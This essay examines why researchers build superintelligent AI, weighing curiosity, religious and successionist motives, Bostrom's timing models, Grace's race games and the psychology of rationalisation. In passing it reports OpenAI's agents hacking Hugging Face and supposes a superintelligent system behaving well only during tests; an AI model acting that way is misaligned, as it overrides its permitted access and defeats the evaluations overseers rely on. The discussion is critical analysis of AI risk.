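Curiosity is common among AI researchers, but they rarely mention it in their papers. *Optimists at Heart* (2022), a study of why people research AI for games, uses Lam's division of scientists' motives into *gold* (money), *ribbons* (prestige) and *puzzles* (intellectual satisfaction). About half of the participants mentioned a personal interest in their topic, and some were studying games they had played for decades. No such interest appeared in any of the papers surveyed for the study.

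Game AI is a long way from superintelligence, and it probably attracts people who are unusually fond of their subject. But the mismatch is still a reason to be careful about inferring motives from published work. A paper that opens with applications to medicine may exist because its author was fascinated by chess. Motives can also be mixed. Some participants had published work only because they were proud of it and wanted to see what people thought, which seems to combine enjoyment of the puzzle with a wish to share the result.

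### Polanyi's defence of curiosity

Many scientists believe that curiosity is the best guide to research. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic argument for this in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagined a group of people putting together a very large jigsaw puzzle. They will finish soonest if everyone watches the others and adds a piece whenever they see where one fits. A supervisor who assigned the pieces would only slow them down, because no single person can see all the opportunities. Scientists likewise choose problems based on what others have published, and then check one another's results. Polanyi concluded that an authority trying to steer science towards useful ends would slow it down, since nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful.

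Hinton's career supports this view. In 1983 most AI researchers were trying to make machines reason with symbols, and research on neural networks survived because some people found them interesting. A committee that funded only the most promising approach might well have given Hinton nothing.

Polanyi supported his claim about usefulness with a story about himself. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were on a BBC radio programme when someone asked what practical use the theory of relativity might have. Neither of them could think of one. Polanyi counted the atomic bomb, which the United States dropped on Japan seven months later, as the answer. The story shows that the uses of science are hard to predict, and that even two brilliant men can fail to foresee a catastrophe in the same year. Scientists can't promise that their work will be harmless if they can't foresee how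 people will use it.

His argument is also about how to make discoveries quickly, not whether they are safe to make. In most of science this distinction hardly matters. If a palaeontologist gets dinosaur feathers wrong, other palaeontologists will correct her and nobody outside the field will suffer. But a mistake in an AI system can do damage before anyone corrects it, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's agents hacked the company.

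Frontier laboratories also lack much of what made Polanyi trust scientists to govern themselves. His argument assumes that scientists pick their own problems, publish what they find and face criticism from their peers. Staff at OpenAI or Anthropic work towards the company's goals and keep many of their methods secret from competitors. The argument fits a university group studying how networks learn much better than it fits a company racing to train the next model.

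A defender of free inquiry could reply that limits on curiosity would also hold back safety research, since nobody knows where the crucial insight will come from in that field either. That is a good objection to having a planner choose everyone's topics, but a much weaker one to a rule that forbids a few specific things. Doctors may not experiment on people without their consent, however curious they are, and medicine has kept advancing.

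### Compulsion

Other observers think "curiosity" is too polite a word. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program in the 1960s called ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed to see people confide in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described the *compulsive programmer*, a bright, dishevelled young man who works at the computer until he is close to collapse. Weizenbaum thought that such a programmer, unlike a professional, wants a problem mainly as a reason to use the computer. He compared these programmers to compulsive gamblers and thought they enjoyed having absolute power over a small world inside the computer.

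Weizenbaum based this portrait on people he observed around him, but he didn't count the compulsive programmers, compare them with obsessive chemists or violinists, or show that they set the direction of AI research. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book moralistic and incoherent.

Researchers could test Weizenbaum's claim. If love of programming drives the people at frontier laboratories, they should be dismayed that Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, because it has taken over the part they loved. Some may be, but others may find a hundred obedient AI agents even harder to walk away from than one obedient computer. A researcher would therefore need to say in advance which reaction would count against the claim.

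His moral argument doesn't depend on any of this, and a person could accept it while thinking the compulsive programmer is a caricature. He held that computers should not do certain things even if they can, such as replace people in work that calls for respect, understanding or love. He also warned against applications whose side effects are irreversible and not entirely foreseeable, a description that fits superintelligence closely.

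### Gods and children

Pamela McCorduck took a warmer view of the field. She interviewed many of its founders for *Machines Who Think* (1979) and placed their work in a long tradition of artificial beings, including Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, and the golem, a clay servant in Jewish legend. She thought AI began with an ancient wish "to forge the gods".

The interviews are decent evidence of what the founders remembered and wanted to say, but the myths are much weaker evidence of anyone's motives. People told stories about flying for thousands of years, but that hardly explains why an engineer takes a job at Boeing. Some of the myths are also warnings, including versions in which the golem runs amok. McCorduck's theory is nearly impossible to refute as a claim about Western culture, because one can always find another old story about a statue coming to life. It is easier to check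 whether it holds for individuals by asking researchers what first drew them in, which Hinton said was holograms.

McCorduck also described the making of artificial minds as an odd form of self-reproduction. Some critics go further and suggest that the men who dominate the field are trying to give birth. In the 1990s, the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among researchers who simulate evolving creatures on computers. In *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), he reports that some of them talked as if they were the gods of their simulated worlds. His evidence is firsthand, unlike that of critics who work only from books, but inferring what people deeply want from how they talk is still interpretation.

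Hinton's images show how risky that step is. He told CBS News that humanity is like someone with a cute tiger cub that may grow up wanting to kill its owner. Yet he told Rogelberg that superintelligent AI should be the mother and people the babies, because a baby controlling its mother is the only example he can think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Both images invite a psychoanalytic reading, but he seems to have picked each one to make his point about control.

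One could test the birth theory by checking whether childless men are especially keen to build AI. If they aren't, a supporter might reply that fathers and mothers have the same wish in a different form, but then the theory would no longer predict anything. A wish for offspring also wouldn't explain why the machine has to be smarter than people. As Good pointed out in the 1960s, people can already produce human intelligence more easily by having children.

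### Heaven and the escape from death

The historian David Noble proposed a religious motive in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He traced Western enthusiasm for technology back to medieval monks who hoped that the useful arts could help restore the perfection humanity lost with Adam, and he found the same hope in modern projects, including AI. He worked mainly from texts, but medieval Europeans gave Christian reasons for almost everything, so the texts don't show whether faith drove the inventions or gave inventors an acceptable way to talk about them. They are even weaker evidence about the motives of a secular engineer who has never heard of these monks.

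Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote about the future much as Jewish and Christian writers had written about the end of the world. In a 2008 article quoted in Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), he says they imagine a "fantastic paradise" that robotics and AI will bring about. For his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci also did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked. He thought that popular books like Moravec's help the field win prestige and funding. If so, some of the talk of paradise may be advertising, and it is poor evidence of what motivates ordinary roboticists.

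Thelot applies the religious reading to people who fear AI as well as to those who welcome it. He describes a pattern of six stages (a corrupt world, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, rescue and utopia) and fits AI into it, with the researcher who solves the alignment problem as the saviour. Thelot concludes from this resemblance that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

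That doesn't follow. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers did find an asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would fit the pattern and still be true. Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. The list is a good reason to ask the next prophet for evidence, but anyone able to read it must live in a world where the predictions failed. Some critics of AI may well enjoy being prophets, and some builders may enjoy being saviours, but neither is evidence of how a superintelligent system would behave.

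The religious pattern is flexible enough to fit many stories, so it is easy to find in texts, but the claim that religion motivates the work can be tested. If Christian hopes drive it, we would expect much less of it where Christianity has had less influence, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek also says it is pursuing AGI. Supporters could answer that ideas spread between cultures, but they would then need to show how this one spread. An obvious study would compare the religious upbringing of people who join frontier laboratories with that of similar programmers who don't, but nobody seems to have done it.

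The wish to escape death is easier to establish, at least for some people, because they say so. Kurzweil has said for decades that he hopes to live until technology can keep him alive indefinitely. That doesn't show that his colleagues share the hope. Hinton concluded in 2023 that "we've got immortality, but it's not for us", as MIT Sloan quotes him. People can copy a digital network onto new hardware when the old hardware fails, but they can't do that with a brain. He reached this view late, so it doesn't rule out an earlier hope of living forever, but when he explains what drew him to the work, he talks about the brain and not about immortality.

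Not wanting to die is also not especially mystical. A researcher who hopes that AI will cure ageing has a reason to build it that depends on what it will do, so other people can ask her how likely a cure is and what risks she would take to get it.

### Asking whether to act on it

People feel curious before they have reasons to pursue something, but their curiosity is unexamined only if they never ask whether to act on it. Ana, the imaginary researcher who works mostly out of curiosity, does ask, and she once dropped a project because she couldn't answer a colleague's objections.

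In 1949, Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers considered whether the United States should develop the hydrogen bomb and advised against it. After President Truman decided to go ahead, they returned to the technical problems and stopped asking whether it should be built. Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA because he was interested in conversation by computer, then spent much of his career asking what such programs should be allowed to do.

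When Bostrom asked Hinton why he was doing the research, Hinton honestly explained what attracted him to it, but he didn't address whether a man who expected governments to terrorise people with AI should help invent it. He took up that question later, and he seems to agree that he was slow to do so, since he wishes he had thought about safety earlier.

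## The reasons given for building it

Curiosity can explain why someone wants to build a smarter-than-human system, but it gives everyone else no reason to accept the danger. Researchers who defend the work in public therefore give other reasons, and Jeff Clune gives them more plainly than most. Clune, a computer scientist, recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which works on self-improving AI (AI that helps build better versions of itself). In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has thought about the question for over a decade and lost many nights of sleep over it. He believes that the benefits will outweigh the risks, that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, and that the technology can help make AI safer.

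### The benefits, and what waiting costs

The benefits argument says that people should build superintelligence because it could relieve an enormous amount of suffering, and because the good it would do outweighs the harm it might do. Clune writes mostly about the first premise. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance, give everyone a nearly free education and spare people from having to wreck ecosystems to get what they want. He states the second premise without giving a probability of catastrophe, so readers can't tell how likely it would have to be before he changed his mind.

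The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to quantify the case for building superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. It might kill her tomorrow, but without it the disease will kill her fairly soon. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he writes, "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies." About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them.

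His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If AI permanently cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years instead. Let *x* be the probability that launching AI kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent.

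That sounds mad, and it comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year life expectancy. If AI only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would drop to 33 percent. In one version of the paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, and in another he calls it "plausible". "Plausible" seems the better word, because the conclusion depends so heavily on how well the medicine works.

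The calculation also compares launching now with never launching. A laboratory could instead launch later, after making the system safer, and we can roughly estimate how long a delay would be worthwhile even if only people now alive count. With a little over 8.2 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. If AI ended all death on the day it arrived, an assumption very generous to the builders, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. Waiting up to 82/62 years, or about 1.3 years, would then be worthwhile to remove one percentage point of risk.

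Amodei's lowest estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent. If we treat that as the chance of extinction, a laboratory that could halve it would have reason to spend up to six and a half years doing so. Building now could therefore be a mistake even if he is right that the benefits exceed the risks.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, a year's delay would mean 31 million more deaths, and removing one percentage point of risk would justify a wait of 2.6 years. If AI gave each person ten extra years rather than an endless life, the average person would lose 50 years to extinction (the 40 she has left and the ten she would have gained), but someone who died during the delay would lose only ten. Removing one point of risk would then justify a wait of more than six years.

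Someone who believes instead that the risk is only 1 percent, and that a year of research would remove a tenth of it, should want to hurry, because waiting that year would save about 8 million expected lives but lose 62 million. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how large the risk is and how quickly research can reduce it. Clune's statement gives no estimate of either.

Bostrom's own models mostly recommend shorter waits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a risk that starts at 20 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year justifies a wait of only about eight months. This is largely because the model has people dying too fast at the start. It gives everyone a constant chance of about 1 in 40 of dying each year, which works out at 40 more years on average. But the world's population is fairly young, and at present only about 1 in 130 people dies each year. Most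 of the deaths come later. For a decision about the next few years the current rate is the better guide, and putting it into Bostrom's model, with nothing else changed, gives these results:

| Risk at the start | Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best wait in Bostrom's model | Best wait at today's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
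| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The 11-year figure is somewhat too high, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they get older. Even so, the wait is eight months or about a decade, depending on one technical assumption.

Bostrom varies other assumptions himself. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, a 50 percent risk changes from worth taking immediately to never worth taking, assuming research can't reduce it. He also finds that old, ill or poor people should want AI sooner than young, comfortable people, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

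This matters when the person choosing the date is not typical of humanity. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. A 60-year-old founder who hopes AI will cure ageing might sincerely want to launch years before it would be good for everyone else. Age doesn't determine anyone's opinion, though. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, and in *Full Speed Ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent". He worries that AI might kill him before he reaches 65.

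All these figures leave out people who don't exist yet. Extinction would also prevent every future generation, and Bostrom notes that in his earlier work, which counted those generations, very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He sets that view aside here. Counting future people would usually favour waiting longer, unless some other danger, such as engineered pandemics, was growing in the meantime.

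The best reply to all this is that nobody can simply choose when AGI arrives. The calculations assume that a delay makes AI safer, but Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Governments might pause too early and lose the will to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to military projects or less scrupulous countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously abrupt once the pause ended. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it, because researchers will learn most about safety from the real system.

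Bostrom's conclusion is therefore much more complicated than "build it". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark also mentions that slowing down near the end might make sense. Like Clune, though, he goes straight from the benefits to going ahead in the heading, without giving a reason to think that further delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. There may be such a reason, but it would be much less convincing if weaker AI systems started to cure the main causes of death, because fewer people would then die while waiting.

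### "Someone else will build it"

Clune's second reason is that humanity is bound to make self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is to help make it safe. Many of his colleagues share the premise, and about half of the researchers in the University College London survey thought AGI inevitable. As a defence of taking part, the argument runs like this:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever I do.
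2. My work changes neither when it arrives nor how safe it is.
3. So my taking part does no harm.

People often argue that smarter-than-human AI will be built eventually, and then act as if they had shown that their own work makes no difference to when it arrives or how safe it is. Even if a bridge is certain to be built, its engineer still affects whether it opens in 2030 or 2040 and whether it falls down.

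Even the first premise is less secure than it sounds. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without a world government to stop them. In the 1940s some physicists arranged to keep nuclear results out of print so that Germany couldn't use them. Technologies can also stall when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from the mould until 1939.

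Someone who believes AI is inevitable can accept all of this. Grace's examples mostly show people delaying a technology, sometimes for decades, rather than giving it up forever. AI may also be harder to hold back than cloning because far more money is at stake. But "someone will build it" is a poor excuse for building AI now if people can delay it by ten years.

Individual researchers may change the date of superintelligence only slightly, but even a slight change could matter a great deal. If the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is 20 percent, and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, one day of research prevents about 470,000 expected deaths, while at most 170,000 people die that day. A researcher who brings superintelligence forward by a day would then do far more expected harm than good. If the risk is 5 percent, a day of research prevents only about 120,000 expected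 deaths, so bringing the date forward would do more good than harm. Nobody knows which estimate of the risk is closer to the truth.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes just one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit goes home thinking he has done no harm, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that when many small contributions add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if that share is too small to notice.

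A researcher who thinks "I'm only one of thousands" is making the bandits' mistake if each of those thousands speeds things up a little. "If I don't do it, someone else will" is a harder excuse to answer. In Glover's example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. He thinks it would be better if his country did no such research, but he knows that another scientist would take the job if he refused it.

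Glover points out that taking the job could still leave the world worse off. The scientist could have done something useful instead, while the person who would replace him might not have. Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research if he accepts and worse of it if he refuses on principle. Refusing also lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job may also damage him, because it is hard to spend years on work you disapprove of without getting used to deceiving people or coming to despise yourself.

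These effects can also build on one another. Glover calls this a spiral: a few people's choices influence others, whose choices influence more people, as when a currency collapses because each person who sells frightens others into selling. One resignation from an AI company might make a second easier. Stafforini quotes Glover's sentence that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

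Glover doesn't think this always settles the matter. A scientist with little influence, a large family to feed and no other job offers might reasonably accept the work. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his paper, explains that he defends judging actions by their consequences, so an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* holds that an act with bad consequences is wrong even if somebody else would have done it. Glover is more convincing, because judging an act by its consequences means comparing it with what would otherwise have happened. People who think it wrong to take part in some things whatever the outcome can still reject the excuse.

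Clune can't use the excuse as easily as a replaceable engineer can, and neither could Altman when he helped to found OpenAI. Even if Clune is right that someone will eventually build self-improving AI, another company might not have pursued it as fast without him.

### When a rival is building it

People who make the inevitability argument often describe a race in which China will win if American companies slow down, or a reckless company will win if a careful one does. Grace used simple two-player games to test whether this is a reason to race.

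In her model of an ordinary arms race, a player spends 1 unit to build weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything, which is a loss of 10 units each. A player who builds alone now expects to lose 1 unit, so if the other side holds back, it is better to hold back too. If the other side builds, a player expects to lose 6 units by building and 10 by holding back. The best move is therefore to do what the other player does.

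With these payoffs, building is always the better move if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and never the better move if it is above 90 percent. Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages don't apply to actual AI companies. But the example shows that a rival's plan to build doesn't automatically justify joining in. People who think disaster is very likely have no reason to race, since coming first would probably mean killing everyone themselves.

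In all versions of the game, both players do better if neither builds than if both do. A government or company that says it is racing only because of its rivals should therefore be keen to negotiate. Grace notes that if only fear of China keeps America from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

The reply is that agreements may fail because a rival could cheat, and that if there is even a small chance of surviving a badly built AI, the winner's values might shape the whole future. Grace takes this seriously but doubts that countries' values differ enough to make racing worth a much higher risk of death. That doubt is fair, though someone who expected a dictator to use superintelligence to stay in power forever might not share it.

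### Replaceable as a builder, needed as a safeguard

Clune's claims about how much his work matters are in some tension. When discussing harm, he says that self-improving AI is coming anyway, so his contribution seems not to matter much, yet he considers his contribution to safety important enough to justify his career. If somebody else would have built the technology without him, perhaps somebody else would have made it safe too.

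He could reasonably answer that his replacement might care less about safety, even if the two were equally good at making systems more capable. Clune says that "the best and brightest minds", especially those who care about safety, should be working on the technology. Nanda also defends staying at DeepMind by pointing to what he can do for safety there.

This answer is consistent, but it justifies some jobs better than others. Nanda works on safety, so if he is good at his job, he makes the system safer without necessarily bringing it closer. Clune co-founded a company whose purpose is to make AI improve itself. If it succeeds, superintelligence may arrive sooner, and his extra care has to make up for the shorter time available.

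Another of Grace's models suggests that this condition is demanding. It assumes that unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and that a reckless rival is putting all its effort into speed. If you put all your effort into safety, you have no chance of building AGI first, but half of your safety work also protects the rival's system. Under these assumptions you should put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning yourself. Different numbers could give a different answer, but a researcher who wants to be a safeguard should at least have compared founding a company with doing safety work that its competitors could use.

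Clune's third reason is partly an answer to this. He argues that building self-improving systems *is* safety work. He and others at his company have developed methods that automatically search for ways AI models fail. One, Rainbow Teaming, generates many varied prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and another, Automated Capability Discovery, has a model explore what models can do. People can then fix the faults these methods find. More powerful versions should find more faults, so Clune concludes that progress in self-improving AI can make AI safer.

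The premise about finding faults is reasonable, and human testers can't try everything. But finding a thousand faults doesn't show that none remain, and a system more intelligent than its testers might behave well only during tests. Clune himself has co-written articles warning that open-ended algorithms, which keep producing new things without a fixed goal, are creative and can surprise people. He also says his methods test existing frontier models. The work he cites therefore shows that automated search is useful for safety, but not that using it requires building a self-improving superintelligence.

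He could reply that tests have to keep up with the systems they test, and Bostrom's point about learning most from the real system supports him. This is a good reason for safety researchers to work closely with the most advanced models, but a weaker reason to build those models sooner, because the researchers would have the same access if the models came later.

One way to test the safeguard argument is to ask whether a founder would hand his company to someone more careful. If he builds only to keep worse people out, he should be glad to. If he wouldn't, he has some other reason for staying. That reason might be a good one, such as wanting to see the cures, but he should then defend it directly.

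Critics who refuse to work at laboratories face the same difficulty in reverse. Someone who resigns in protest assumes she will influence others, but Glover thinks most individuals have little such influence. If a less cautious person takes her job and nobody notices she has gone, leaving may have made things worse. She too needs to ask who would replace her and what she would do instead.

### Why careful developers want to lead

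Some laboratories go further and argue that careful developers should lead. They reason that somebody will build superintelligence and that whoever leads will have the most influence over how safe it is, so it is better for a careful company to lead than a reckless one. They believe they are more careful than the others and conclude that they should try to lead. Amodei's account of Anthropic's founding, which describes a middle way between abstaining and rushing, contains much of this argument.

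Every company can claim to be the most careful, but they can't all be right. OpenAI and then Anthropic began with such hopes, and Clune now says that Recursive will prioritise safety. Each new company might be more careful than the ones before it, but it also gives the others another rival to keep up with. If that makes them hurry, the newcomer's own caution may not compensate.

Grace argues that winning the race is also futile for a careful team if it can't do enough to stop the AI killing everyone, and that racing leaves less time to work out how to prevent that. A careful team is better than a careless one, but neither should build a system that nobody knows how to make safe.

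A lead is useful mainly because the leader can use it to slow down. In several of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause before deployment is about 1.3 years. A laboratory four months ahead would fall behind if it paused that long, unless its competitors paused too. The argument depends on either a very large lead or an agreement, and a close race makes both harder to get. It also depends on the leader actually stopping when the time comes, so laboratories that rely on it invite people to check whether they have kept their promises.

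The strongest argument for having careful companies in the lead is that reckless ones might otherwise take their place. Grace reports the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that criticism of AI companies will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, leaving reckless ones to build smarter-than-human systems first. This is a serious objection to asking one careful company to stop on its own. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that binds every company, because a careful company would keep its position while everyone slowed down. A laboratory that believes its own argument should therefore want such a rule, if it can be enforced.

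### Letting AI replace humanity

All of these arguments assume that human extinction would be terrible. Successionists think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. They argue that what matters is consciousness, intelligence or some other quality that doesn't depend on being human, and that AI could have far more of it than people do. So they think a world in which AI had replaced people could be better than ours, and that preventing it would be wrong.

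The idea has been around in AI for decades. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" and expected them to take over from us. Sutton's comparison to the species that humans replaced is a more recent example. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. Page's opinion mattered because Google had bought DeepMind the year before. But Vox's single sentence about the quarrel is weak evidence of what he believed then, and even weaker evidence of what he believes now.

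Vox's reporter also attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. Dan Faggella, who organised it, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be okay if humans didn't survive, because companies had trained AI on human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

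Libraries hold a lot of human writing too, and nobody thinks saving the books would make up for killing people. Faggella's version is better because it depends on AI having experiences of its own, but nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious. If people handed the world to machines that felt nothing, the consciousness that successionists wanted to preserve would be lost.

Even if we could be sure that the machines were conscious and happier than we are, it wouldn't follow that anyone may let them replace the people who exist now. A couple who could have a cleverer and happier child aren't entitled to kill the one they already have. Sutton's comparison with earlier species has a similar problem. Humans did replace other species, but that doesn't show that being replaced was good for those species or that they should have helped.

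The article objects that value is always value to someone, and that human beings are valuable to themselves. Successionists can reply that conscious machines would also be someone, and that favouring our own species is a prejudice. They can also point out, as the article grants, that humans have always been changing and won't look the same in a million years. These replies are a good case for treating conscious machines decently if we ever build them, and perhaps for letting people change themselves, but they don't justify ignoring the interests of eight billion people who want to go on living.

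Successionism is also an odd reason to hurry. The benefits argument counts against delay because people are dying every day, but someone who can accept everyone dying can hardly appeal to that. Even by successionist standards, a machine that wiped people out in pursuit of some trivial goal would be a terrible successor. A century spent making sure the successors were worthy would be a tiny fraction of a future that might last billions of years.

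Some people in the effective accelerationism movement want to hurry anyway. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, describes it as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Even if the universe has such a drive, the first machine a company builds might not be good.

Nobody seems to know how many AI researchers are successionists, because surveys of researchers' goals and worries didn't cover this. Vox says the view is not fringe, and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were at the symposium. But attending doesn't imply agreement, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said there that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Vox also reports that Altman once told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me", which sounds more like a boast about speed than a wish for human extinction. At least one researcher at a major company holds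 the view, and probably several do. Finding out how many would require an anonymous survey of laboratory staff.

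## What rationalisation is and how psychologists detect it

Psychologists say that a person has rationalised her choice of work if she took it up for some other reason but has come to believe that an argument for it persuaded her. The argument itself can be excellent. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, as people often call an argument a rationalisation just because it seems too convenient.

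*Rationalisation* is finding reasons for a choice after making it, and mistaking them for the reasons one made it. The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes it as the opposite of rational action. Someone who rationalises acts first and then works out what she would have had to believe and want for the act to make sense, whereas someone who acts rationally works out what to do from what she already believes and wants. Cushman adds that people often go on to adopt the beliefs and desires they arrive at by rationalising.

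### Rationalising, lying and explaining late

Suppose Tom takes a job in Lisbon because his girlfriend lives there. A year later he tells his mother that he took it for the training. He is lying if he remembers his real reason, but rationalising if he now believes the training was the reason.

*Confabulation* is a sincere but false account of why one did something. Every rationalisation includes one, since Tom is wrong about what moved him. But a confabulated account doesn't have to make the choice look reasonable. If Tom wrongly believes he signed the contract because he had skipped lunch and felt light-headed, he is confabulating but not justifying his choice. He may also have nothing to hide. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of the research, distinguishes cases in which people push away an unwelcome truth from cases in which they lack access to their own mental processes.

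*Motivated reasoning* is letting the conclusion one wants bias how one weighs the evidence. Tom does this if he reads the good reviews of the firm carefully and skims the bad ones. This can influence his choice before he makes it or help him rationalise it afterwards. He may also reason this way when he has no choice to make, such as when he persuades himself that a lump on his neck is harmless.

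It's also possible that the training really did decide it, and that Tom didn't say so until his mother asked. His explanation would then be true, even though he gave it late. Similarly, a nurse may call a doctor because a patient looks wrong to her, and only later work out that she was reacting to the colour of his lips.

A rationalised choice can still be a good one. If the firm's training is the best in Europe, that is a good reason for Tom to take the job, whenever he thought of it. If he and his girlfriend later separate and he stays in Lisbon for the training, the reason that began as a rationalisation has become his actual motive. But when someone has rationalised a choice, we can't treat the choice itself as evidence that they had weighed the reason they give and found it strong enough to act on.

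### Why shoppers chose the stockings on the right

Nobody can directly observe why a person did something, so psychologists set up a choice, control something that influences it, and compare the person's explanation with what they know about that influence.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes two such studies, presented to passers-by as consumer surveys. In one, 378 people judged which of four nightgowns was the best quality. In the other, 52 people compared four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. People tended to pick the item furthest to the right, and they preferred the right-most stockings to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

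These shoppers didn't know what had influenced them, but they may have been right about their motivating reasons. Nobody thinks, "This pair is on the right, so it must be better made." Perhaps they looked along the table from left to right, and the last pair they handled felt best. A shopper who said she chose the softest pair would then be right about her reason, and unaware only of why that pair had seemed softest.

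Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, without observing their mental processes at all. Sometimes the explanation happens to be right. Some of their better evidence comes from 152 students who read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect, so those who had may well have been guessing too.

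Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions turned out no better than the participants' reports, but their results still can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Critics also complained that they never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that they used unsuitable statistical tests. One critic reanalysed a study by Nisbett and another colleague and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking.

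Studies that compare groups also can't show which participants were mistaken about their reasons. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 percent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and gave explanations such as "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it without the cue, so their explanations may have been right.

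### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson's paper became famous, but Hall, Johansson and colleagues wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that no research programme had carried on the work. They hoped to fill the gap with a method that catches individuals in a mistake.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues first used this method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The team excluded two people who saw through clumsy tricks, which left 354 switches. Participants noticed 46 of them (13 percent) at the time. Even counting suspicions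 voiced only afterwards, they detected no more than 26 percent.

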